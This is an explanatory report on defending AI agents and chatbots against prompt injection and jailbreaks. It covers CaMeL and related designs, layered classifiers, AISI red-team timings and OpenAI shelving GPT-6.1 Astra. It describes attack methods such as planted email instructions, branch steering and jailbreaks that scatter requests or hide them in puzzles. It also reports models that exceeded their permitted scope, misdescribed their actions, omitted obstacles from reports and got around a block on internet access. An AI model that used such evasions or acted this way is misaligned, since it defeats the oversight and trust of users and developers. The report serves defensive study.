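Google responded differently when another security company, XM Cyber, reported a problem in Vertex AI, Google's service for building AI systems. Someone with minimal permissions could take control of an account with far greater permissions and read every chat session. Google said the services were "working as intended". The problem was in how the service assigned permissions and did not involve prompt injection, but customers were similarly left to check for themselves who held the lower-level permissions.

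A dispute in 2026 concerned the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced and many companies use to connect models to outside tools and data. Under its STDIO method, an application starts a tool as a program on the same computer. The security company OX reported that attackers could use this method to run their own commands if an application passed on input without checking it. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* gives OX's account of the scale and of Anthropic's response.

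According to OX, Anthropic declined to change the protocol, regarded the way STDIO starts programs as a secure default, and considered developers responsible for checking their own inputs. That fuller argument comes from OX, Anthropic's critic. Anthropic itself put only the word "expected" on record and did not answer VentureBeat's request for comment.

There is a reasonable case for that position, since STDIO exists to start programs and the application's developer can judge better than the protocol's designer which programs it should start. OX objected to relying on some 200,000 developers to make that check correctly. Its research led to more than ten CVE numbers for serious flaws in separate products, including LiteLLM, LangFlow and Windsurf, so several development teams had failed to make the check correctly. Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, told Infosecurity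 Magazine that the research revealed "a shocking gap" in the security of basic AI infrastructure.

The MCP flaw also differs from prompt injection in that it lies in ordinary code, where a developer can write a rule about which commands to accept and a computer will enforce it. OX and Anthropic disagreed about who should write that rule. Nobody yet knows how to write an equivalent rule inside the model to stop prompt injection.

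## Redesigning the system around the model, 2023 to 2026

Some researchers have tried to contain prompt injection with rules in the software around the model. They assume that an attacker's text can get any model that reads it to follow the attacker's instructions, and they limit what the model can do when that happens. Developers have to rebuild the agent to do this, and the rebuilt agent can't do some of the tasks it could do before.

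### Two models instead of one

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant between two language models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, such as one for sending email. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them and carries out the actions.

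If a user asks for a summary of the latest email, for example, the privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch the email, and the controller stores it as $VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as $VAR2 and displays it on the privileged model's command. The privileged model, which has the tools, sees only the two labels, so instructions in the email never reach it.

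The summary could also contain an injection, so the controller must never show it to the privileged model. Willison allowed an exception for answers that software can check, such as a choice from a fixed set of categories.

Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text through would undo the protection. It also fails if someone tricks the user into pasting the attacker's text into a request. Willison also expected little from asking users to approve every action, because people soon learn to click "OK" as fast as possible.

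### How CaMeL works

Debenedetti and colleagues identified a gap in the two-model pattern in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind. The quarantined model cannot use tools, but the assistant still acts on what that model returns. If the quarantined model is asked to find Bob's address, an attacker's text can make it return a different one.

The paper's remedy is a system named CaMeL. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, described it as the first mitigation he had seen that claimed strong guarantees. CaMeL keeps the two models but has the privileged one write a short program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from.

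For the request "send the report to the address in Bob's email", the program might look like this:

```
email   = get_latest_email(sender="Bob")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the address for the report", email)
report  = get_file("report")
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=report)
```

CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

1. The privileged model writes the program from the user's request alone, before the system opens the email.
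2. The interpreter fetches the email and attaches a tag, called a capability, that records its source and who may read it.
3. The quarantined model finds the address. The interpreter tags the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a rule that the recipient must be trusted. An address the user already trusts passes. If the address is unknown, the system can ask the user to approve it.

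An attacker who can write to this inbox might try either of two attacks:

| Text in the email | Ordinary agent | Two-model pattern | CaMeL with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction to forward other messages | May forward them | Has no such step | Has no such step |
| A false address for Bob | May send the report to the attacker | May send the report to the attacker | Blocks the message or asks the user |

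CaMeL protects less well against the false address than against the added instruction. The interpreter records that the address came from an email but cannot check whether it belongs to Bob, so a rule that stops the false address would also stop a genuine new one. If the developer never wrote that rule, or the user approves the false address, the report goes to the attacker.

The stronger protection is called control-flow integrity, a term borrowed from computer security. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) define an agent as having this property if its actions stay within a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted text may affect which branch of the plan the agent takes, but it cannot add a new branch.

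### What the protection costs

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, which simulates office, banking, travel and messaging work and plants injections in what the agent reads. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises the original result by saying that CaMeL eliminated nearly all attacks with comparable task performance. In later tests, other researchers also found that it stopped nearly all attacks, but they often found a much greater loss of usefulness.

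*SecureClaw* (2026) tested CaMeL against 629 attacks, none of which succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system completed 59. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL to run the comparison, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, tested CaMeL on the banking tasks with its rules on and off. With the rules off, the two models remain separate but the interpreter does not check where values came from. They also tested Randori, an agent of their own:

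| System | Model | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, rules off | GPT-5.2 | 1 of 240 | 66.7 |
| CaMeL, rules on | GPT-5.2 | 0 of 231 | 37.5 |
| CaMeL, rules off | MiMo-v2.5 | 4 of 382 | 70.8 |
| CaMeL, rules on | MiMo-v2.5 | 0 of 357 | 37.5 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 2 of 432 | 75.0 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 0 of 432 | 64.6 |

The rules stopped the last few attacks but reduced the number of tasks CaMeL completed by almost half. The test used only 16 different tasks, each run three times, so the completion rates have wide margins of error. Separating the models stopped most of the attacks. In about two-thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attack needed an action that would never appear in a program written for the user's task.

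Randori recovers some of the lost tasks through what Garby and colleagues call endorsement. Before the planning model sees any outside data, it can declare in its program that a sensitive action may use a particular untrusted value. A user can then have the agent pay a bill described in a file. Both successful attacks on Randori exploited endorsement by replacing the contents of such a file with a false request for payment.

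The CaMeL paper had reported the same case from its tests and placed it outside the threats CaMeL was meant to stop. Tracking where data comes from cannot distinguish a false bill from a real one if both would arrive in the same file, so a system can either refuse all such payments or accept the risk of paying a false bill.

The rules also depend on the interpreter tracking data correctly, and Garby and colleagues found cases where it did not. CaMeL's interpreter marks a variable as secret only if it runs the line that changes the variable, so a program can reveal a secret through a line that it skips. The code that retries failed programs is also outside the tracked part of the system, so each retry can reveal one bit of a secret, and enough retries can reveal all of it. Developers can repair these errors because they are in ordinary code. Garby and colleagues built an interpreter with machine-checked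 proofs that rule out this kind of error.

CaMeL takes more computing as well. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which proposes a different defence, found that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median task, using GPT-4o. Some of that work could go to a smaller model, because reading text is easier than planning. As Willison notes, the smaller model could run on the user's computer, so the company supplying the planning model would never see the user's email.

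### When the agent has to read before it can plan

CaMeL works best when the planning model can predict the steps of a task. Some requests, such as "read this file and follow its instructions", leave the steps to the untrusted text. On one such task in Garby and colleagues' tests, the planning model wrote a program that could carry out any instructions in the file. With the rules off, this gave the attacker back the control that the separation had removed.

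Agents that operate a computer through its screen normally look at the screen after every click, but a planning model that must not see untrusted content has to write its whole plan without seeing the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by having the model plan for many possible screens in advance. The plans contained about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks, and roughly half of each plan was there only in case something unexpected appeared.

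The redesigned agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a standard test of computer use. Some smaller open models improved by up to 19%, perhaps because the new method made them work in a more orderly way.

Even then, an attacker could influence which branch the agent took. Foerster and colleagues, who call this branch steering, put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan already included a step for dismissing such notices, so the agent could click the fake one and land on the attacker's site. Rules about trusted recipients do not help much, because "click at this point on the screen" could mean almost anything. The researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to check each click, but they regard any such defence as probabilistic.

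### When agents call other agents

Companies increasingly build systems in which one agent divides a job among several others. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's guarantee can fail in such a system even if CaMeL protects each agent individually.

In their example, a user asks a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants over Slack, a messaging service. One agent fetches the records from a database, where an attacker has planted an instruction to email them to an outside address. The coordinating agent correctly treats the records as untrusted, but then copies the summary into its request to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model reads the attacker's instruction and adds a step to send the email.

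The security company NCC Group gives a general rule for this situation in *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*: a model that receives another model's output deserves no more trust than the first model did. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions about what users can request, the guarantee fails for any system of this type with more than one agent and a source of untrusted data.

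Their repair, multi-CaMeL, resembles the parameterised query that cured SQL injection. An agent sends its instruction in one field and any data from outside in another, and the receiving agent's planning model sees only the first. The interpreter refuses to run a program that mixes them. The researchers tried 949 attacks on each of five models:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL (%) | With CaMeL in each agent (%) | With multi-CaMeL (%) |
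|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the reductions were 13.4 points and less than one. These tests applied no rules about data, and adding them would probably have lowered the completion rate further.

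Some of the loss is avoidable. A planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing that output, so the researchers had to add a description of each tool's output format. A developer would need to write these descriptions only once for each set of tools.

### Designs for narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They ask instead which more limited agents would still be useful. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six ways to achieve this, at least in part:

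| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Very little through outside data |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading anything | Change what those actions contain, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get the wrong answer for the attacker's own document |
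| Dual LLM | Willison's two-model pattern | Change the text that the quarantined model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | Change the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model composes its reply | Influence the steps taken before the deletion |

The right pattern depends on the job. A shop's customer-service bot can work from a fixed list, though it will turn away reasonable requests that nobody anticipated. An assistant that sorts files could commit to using only search and move commands, but an injection could still make it search for confidential files and move them to a public drive. The map-reduce pattern is safer here, because a malicious file can affect only how the assistant treats that file.

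Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that an email and calendar assistant loses little from planning first, because strangers' messages should rarely decide what it does next. The plan does need some flexibility. For instance, to tell a user's regular collaborators about a holiday, the assistant has to write to people whose names it does not yet know. An attacker's email could still cause the assistant to hide private information in a reply in invisible characters, which a user might miss even after checking the draft carefully.

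### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Developers who do not want to build an interpreter can start by checking what an agent can access. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against combining the three conditions that the Copilot leaks shared. Removing any one of them, such as the agent's ability to send information out, blocks this kind of theft even if the model follows the attacker's instructions.

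Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to other kinds of harm. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, such as a person's approval. In Meta's example of an email assistant, the developer could let the agent read only messages from trusted senders, keep it away from real private data, or have a person check each draft to a new recipient. An agent may also change which of the three it has during a session. For example, it could search the web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

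The main objection is that two properties can be enough for an attack. In a discussion of his post *New prompt injection papers*, Willison pointed out that Meta's diagram wrongly marked one pair as safe. An agent that reads untrustworthy input and can change things may do damage without access to anything private. For example, an agent that moderates a public website might delete its pages. Willison added that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

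*Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a similar criticism from Ariel Fogel, a security researcher who contributes to OWASP. Fogel said research had already shown attacks working with only two properties, though the article does not identify the research. He still considered both rules helpful for limiting damage. Meta intends its own rule only to prevent the most serious consequences, so it does not cover, for example, false information in an agent's answer.

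Fogel also warned that familiar restrictions can fail when the user is an agent. In some attacks, a list of approved commands helped the attacker because it already contained every command the attack needed.

### Separating instructions from data inside the model

Developers would not need to rebuild their agents if the model itself could keep instructions and data apart. Several methods aim at this:

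- Instruction hierarchy trains a model to give the developer's instructions priority over the user's, and the user's over anything in fetched text.
- StruQ puts instructions and data in separate marked sections and trains the model to ignore commands in the data section.
- SecAlign shows the model pairs of answers, one that obeys an injected command and one that does not, and trains it to prefer the second.
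- ASIDE changes the model's architecture. It rotates the list of numbers that represents each data token, so the same word enters the model in a different form depending on whether it is part of an instruction or part of the data.

These methods let the agent read and then decide what to do, so they can preserve more of its usefulness. *AgentDyn* (2026) compared five defences on tasks that change as the agent works. Meta's version of SecAlign did best, completing 53.4% of the tasks under attack, compared with about 80% on AgentDojo.

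These methods have resisted adaptive attacks poorly where researchers have tested them. Nasr and colleagues got past StruQ and Meta's SecAlign almost every time. They did not test ASIDE, so their results don't show whether changing the architecture would work better. But ASIDE, like the other three methods, relies on what the model learns in training, and nothing outside the model enforces the separation.

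### Whether redesign solves the problem

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that prompt injection was "not fully solved". Someone has to write CaMeL's rules and keep them up to date, and users who get too many approval requests will stop reading them. Redesign still limits what an attacker can achieve. A new phrasing may get past a trained model or a classifier, but under CaMeL no phrasing in an email can add a step to the program, provided the interpreter works correctly.

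The value of that guarantee is hard to judge from benchmarks. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL would have made it somewhat less useful without blocking any more of those attacks. But the test used a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating the result as general immunity. They cite a large adaptive test that found successful attacks against every leading model it covered.

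The case for redesign is therefore strongest where a single successful attack would do serious damage and the work is predictable, as with payments to known suppliers. It is much weaker for an agent that explores the web, because the agent has to change its plans based on what it finds. Stronger models may narrow this difference, since CaMeL reduced their usefulness less, but they still cannot plan for instructions the system prevents them from reading.

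There is little public evidence that companies use full separation in their products. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) described CaMeL as an academic prototype and listed three gaps to close before businesses could rely on it: it trusts the user's original request, does not prevent manipulated output, and can leak information through side channels such as timing, as in the Spectre attacks. Researchers at the company AI Sequrity helped write both 2026 studies that extend CaMeL, which suggests commercial interest but not adoption.

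The restrictions vendors have announced are simpler and closer to the Rule of Two. For example, Microsoft offers an option to keep outside messages from Copilot, and OpenAI advises users to keep its browser agent logged out. Both are optional, so they protect customers only as long as those customers are willing to do without the restricted functions.

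## Safeguards in layers, restricted access and withheld models, 2024 to 2026

Redesigning an agent can limit what a stranger's text makes it do, but does little against a jailbreak, because the system is supposed to follow its user's instructions and the answer itself may be harmful. Developers who cannot remove the cause place several safeguards between the user and a harmful answer. They also restrict who may use certain abilities of their most capable models, and in September 2026 OpenAI withheld a model from release altogether.

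### The layers

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, which the company released that September. OpenAI rates the model "Critical" in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The protections follow an order that other large developers also use, at least in part:

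1. Refusal training. The model itself declines harmful requests. In OpenAI's tests with cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%.

2. Classifiers on requests and answers. These catch some of what the model fails to refuse. OpenAI also uses classifiers that examine the model's internal values while it works.

3. Account monitoring. OpenAI looks for misuse across several conversations, since an attacker can split a harmful project into requests that seem harmless one at a time. Accounts that it considers risky get a model that refuses more.

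4. Rapid retraining. When someone reports a new jailbreak, the developer updates the classifiers or the model. OpenAI has a team on call at all hours and reruns old jailbreaks to make sure they stay blocked.

5. Vetted access. A request to find a flaw and prove that someone could exploit it may read the same whether it comes from a defender or a criminal, so the text alone cannot settle whether to answer. OpenAI at first gave Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities only to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to approved defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

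Refusal training alone gives weak protection because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, which is what a refusal rate of 91.5% leaves, the chance that at least one of ten attempts would work is:

```
1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59
```

Attackers learn from each failure, so real attempts are not independent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore includes a test in which automated attackers adjust their approach over several turns, and the model passes only if it resists every attempt in a series. Astra did better than earlier models on this test, which OpenAI ran without the classifiers. It also did better on a fixed set of jailbreaks, but that comparison favours Astra because OpenAI had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models.

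If a classifier then caught 95% of the harmful answers that got past refusal training, only about 0.4% of single attempts would succeed (0.085 × 0.05). This calculation is valid only if the two layers fail independently, but attackers look for a prompt that defeats both.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The most detailed public tests of such classifiers come from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to block and to allow. For chemical weapons, the list allowed explanations of high-school chemistry and blocked help with purifying restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training wrote example requests and answers for each category. The researchers then translated and paraphrased these examples and disguised them with known jailbreaks.

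They used the examples to train one classifier that reads the request and another that reads the answer. After each token, the second classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and it can stop the answer partway through. To cover a new danger, developers can edit the list and generate new examples, which makes rapid retraining easier.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version for prizes of up to $15,000. They had to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers chose this goal because a person without expertise would need reliable help with many steps.

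The participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task, with a central estimate of 4,720. None got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. When the researchers required about the same detail as an unguarded model, the best result was six questions. One report had looked like a complete success, but only because a programming error, unrelated to the classifier's accuracy, let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had triggered.

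This early version, which resisted 3,000 hours of human attack, refused too many harmless requests to be suitable for general use. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version to block chemical-weapons information. In automated tests, the later version stopped more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model.

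#### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that defeated the original design in further testing. In one, the attacker scattered a harmful request across innocent-looking material and had the model reassemble it. In the other, the model disguised its answer, sometimes so that it made sense only to someone who had read the request, which the classifier that checked answers did not receive.

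These attacks also made the model less capable, and so a worse adviser. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. But the difference between the two attacks suggested that someone could find one that reduced the model's capability less.

Anthropic's researchers responded with an "exchange classifier", which reads the request and the answer together. It used 50% more compute than the earlier pair of classifiers. To reduce this, they screened everything with a smaller classifier and sent only suspicious exchanges to the larger one. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple calculation on internal values the model has already produced while writing its answer. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

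Cunningham and colleagues again paid people to attack each version, this time with eight questions. They counted a technique as a high-risk flaw if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Techniques that answered all eight | Ordinary requests refused (%) | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) |
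|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038 | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036 | 27.8 |
| Final version, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050 | 3.5 |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. They found one high-risk flaw, which took 30 hours to find. The probe's errors also overlapped less with the main classifier's than two ordinary classifiers' errors did with each other, so the probe seemed to add something that another classifier would not have. This is some evidence that combining different kinds of safeguards protects better than adding more of the same kind.

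The reduction in computing is the clearest result. The gain in security is less certain. At the earlier design's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced only three or four high-risk flaws, so finding just one could be partly luck. The versions also protected different Claude models. Although no paid participant found a universal jailbreak for the third version in the table, outside experts did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

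Cunningham and colleagues compare their wrongful refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported in 2025, but their rebuilt copy of the earlier design had a rate of only 0.073%. Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than the new design, such as different training data or a less cautious threshold.

### How many harmless requests a classifier blocks

Small error rates affect many people on a large service. If users send 10 million harmless requests and a classifier wrongly blocks 0.5% of them, it blocks 50,000. Suppose that attackers also send 1,000 harmful requests and the classifier catches 95% of those:

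| Wrongly blocked (%) | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests blocked | Share of blocked requests that were harmful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50,000 | 950 | 1.9 |
| 0.05 | 5,000 | 950 | 16.0 |

Even at the lower rate, about five in six blocked requests are harmless. Closing accounts after a single block would therefore mostly punish innocent people, which is a reason to look for patterns across conversations before acting against an account. The false alarms also explain the two-stage design. If the probe flags 5.5% of 10 million requests, the second classifier checks those 550,000, and most of the users still get their answer.

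Wrongful refusals also affect some users more than the average suggests. A chemist or a security engineer may see them every day, while a novelist may never see one. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes stop legitimate work, including defensive security and long tasks that did not appear to involve security. A developer can reduce these errors by raising the score at which the classifier blocks a request, but more attacks then get through. It can also lower that score and accept more wrongful refusals as a safety margin, as Anthropic did with the classifier for Claude Fable 5.

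### How long experts need

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models, often before release. It measures safeguards by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that jailbreaking the second took 40 times as much expert effort for certain kinds of malicious request. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours. AISI still found weaknesses in every system it had tested.

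The 40-fold figure does not apply to the whole industry. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the leader of AISI's red team said that some companies' latest models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others' about five hours. Times also varied greatly with the type of request, because companies had concentrated their safeguards on a few dangerous subjects. A model that resists questions about weapons for hours may produce abusive text almost at once.

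In April 2026, AISI reported a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request its testers tried, including multi-step tasks. The jailbreak took six hours of expert effort, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure. That is no longer than the "several hours" in the earlier report, but the two results may concern different subjects, so they do not show that progress had stopped.

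Expert hours are an imperfect measure of what a criminal would need. In earlier work on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave AISI access to unreleased prototypes, to versions of its models with some protections removed, and to the reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some safeguards so testers could attack the others separately. An outsider without this help would probably take longer. But the measure leaves out automated work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI's testers using a program to send thousands of prompts to one system until it gave them a recipe for a lethal mixture. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

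AISI's latest findings concern what an attacker would gain from a jailbreak. In December 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a simulated company network called Zero Energy, its hardest test of this kind. The test had taken five months to design, build and secure, and GPT-6.2 Astra finished it in just over five hours. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) notes that the models had no safeguards during the test and faced no human defenders. The result means that a successful jailbreak could now do more damage, but it does not show how hard either model is to jailbreak, because there were no safeguards to get past.

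### Whether a higher cost protects people

Developers regard the increasing effort that jailbreaks require as real protection. Many people who would misuse a chatbot lack the skill or patience for hours of work, and those who persist give the company more chances to notice them. The attacks on Anthropic's classifiers also left the model less able to help.

The main objection is that only the first attacker has to pay to develop a technique. If six hours of expert work costs $1,200 and a thousand people then copy the technique, the cost works out to $1.20 per person. *Policy Pulse* similarly notes that one finding like the GPT-5.5 jailbreak could affect hundreds of millions of people who use the model through other companies' products.

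But a widely shared jailbreak is also easier for the developer to find. Once it appears on a public forum, the developer can train a classifier on it, and account monitoring may pick up the same unusual prompt from many users. An attacker who wants a technique to keep working has a reason to keep it secret, which limits how many people can use it. The protection left after a six-hour jailbreak therefore depends on how quickly the developer responds and how easily attackers can then reword the technique. Rewording may be easy, since variants of a known attack survived every repair that PatchBench tested.

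Making safeguards take longer to break helps least against a well-funded group that keeps its technique secret. Six hours of work, or even a hundred, is not much for a government. Such a group may still struggle to use the technique for long without the company noticing, but no published test measures how often monitoring catches a careful attacker.

### Mathematical arguments that no safeguard can be complete

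Two theoretical papers go further, arguing that certain safeguards can always be bypassed. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023) consider a model whose output behaves like a mixture of two sources, one well behaved and one badly behaved. Training has made the badly behaved source very unlikely but has not eliminated it.

Each sentence that an attacker writes can make the bad source a better explanation for the text so far. The model continues the text accordingly. If a is the initial share of the bad source, and each sentence is k times as likely under the bad source as under the good one, then after n sentences:

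```
odds of bad behaviour = (a / (1 − a)) × k^n
```

Suppose that a is one in a million and k is 2. After 20 sentences the odds are about even, and after 30 they are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of bad behaviour. More safety training might reduce a to one in a billion, but the attacker would then need only about ten more sentences. Anthropic saw a similar pattern with many-shot jailbreaking, where refusal training increased the number of examples an attacker needed without stopping the attack.

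The proof holds only if the mixture describes the model fairly, the two sources remain distinguishable as the text grows, and the attacker can write a prompt as long as necessary. It does not apply if training removes the behaviour completely. It establishes only that a suitable prompt exists. The attacker still has to find it, and a separate classifier may block it.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker could get past such classifiers by hiding a harmful request in a mathematical puzzle that takes a certain amount of computation to solve. The model has enough computing power to solve it, but the filter, which has to use less computation than the model, does not. The filter also cannot distinguish the puzzle from one that hides a harmless request, so a filter that blocked all such puzzles would block the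 harmless ones too. The paper also describes a setting in which filtering the model's answers is infeasible.

This argument relies on standard kinds of cryptographic assumption, chiefly that nobody has a shortcut for solving the puzzles. It proves that models with this weakness can exist, but not that ChatGPT or Claude is one of them. Still, the scattered requests that defeated Anthropic's first classifiers worked on a cruder version of the same principle, because the model could piece together something the filter had failed to recognise.

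Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model cannot guarantee safety. Anthropic's probe reads the model's internal values, so it is not quite such a filter, but nobody has proved that probes are secure either. Neither paper estimates how much time or money an attack would take, or covers what happens when a company closes the attacker's account. The papers give good reason to distrust claims of complete protection, but they do not show that safeguards are worthless if they take attackers weeks of work to defeat.

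### Models with public weights

Most of these layers work only while the developer runs the model. No company monitors the conversations of people who run their own copies, or checks who they are. Refusal training comes with the weights, but anyone who has them can fine-tune the model to undo it. If a red team later reports a jailbreak, the developer cannot recall the copies.

Models with public weights therefore have to be tested before release. Testers can measure how hard it is to get past the safeguards of a model on a company's servers, but if the weights will be public, they should test what the model could do without safeguards, on the assumption that someone will remove them. AISI's Zero Energy test, with its protections switched off, is close to the kind of test needed to decide whether to release a model's weights.

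The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with public weights, in spring 2026. *Policy Pulse* reports that the center used 285 hacking challenges and judged the model to be about eight months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity. If the gap stays about that size, restricting access to a closed model gives defenders only months to prepare.

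Withholding weights also makes structural flaws harder to study, because much of what researchers know about them comes from models they could download. The search that produced transferable jailbreaks in 2023 and the PatchBench tests of 2026 both relied on such models. A developer deciding whether to publish weights has to balance the benefits for research and ordinary uses against the risk of a mistake it could not reverse.

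### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

A company that finds a serious problem before release can also withhold the model. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The problem was the model's own conduct rather than a jailbreak. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that, in the company's own tests, the model sometimes went beyond its permitted task without checking with the user and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. OpenAI described the model as more deceptive than its predecessor.

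Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal's original report did not identify. Without the tests or their results, outsiders cannot judge how serious the fault was or whether more training would have corrected it.

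The problem behind the GPT-6.1 Astra pause does not seem to have been simple to fix. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a tension between making a model persist with difficult work, at which GPT-6.1 Astra had improved, and keeping it from taking unauthorised steps. The article treats the pause as separate from an incident on 20 September, in which an agent in training got around a block on internet access. OpenAI said that agent was a different model.

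Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra caused far less disruption than withdrawing a model already in use would have, because no customer had yet built anything on it. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model, went on general sale in October with the protections built for GPT-6 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Neither article establishes whether OpenAI built GPT-6.2 Astra from the shelved model or kept using the shelved model internally.

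According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the replacement performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of its conduct but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly for a similar fault. The replacement also resisted jailbreaks less well at first, so OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the model would refuse. At launch, the company planned to offer the version with fewer cybersecurity refusals only to a smaller, separately approved group.

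## What developers accept as a report, 2018 to 2026

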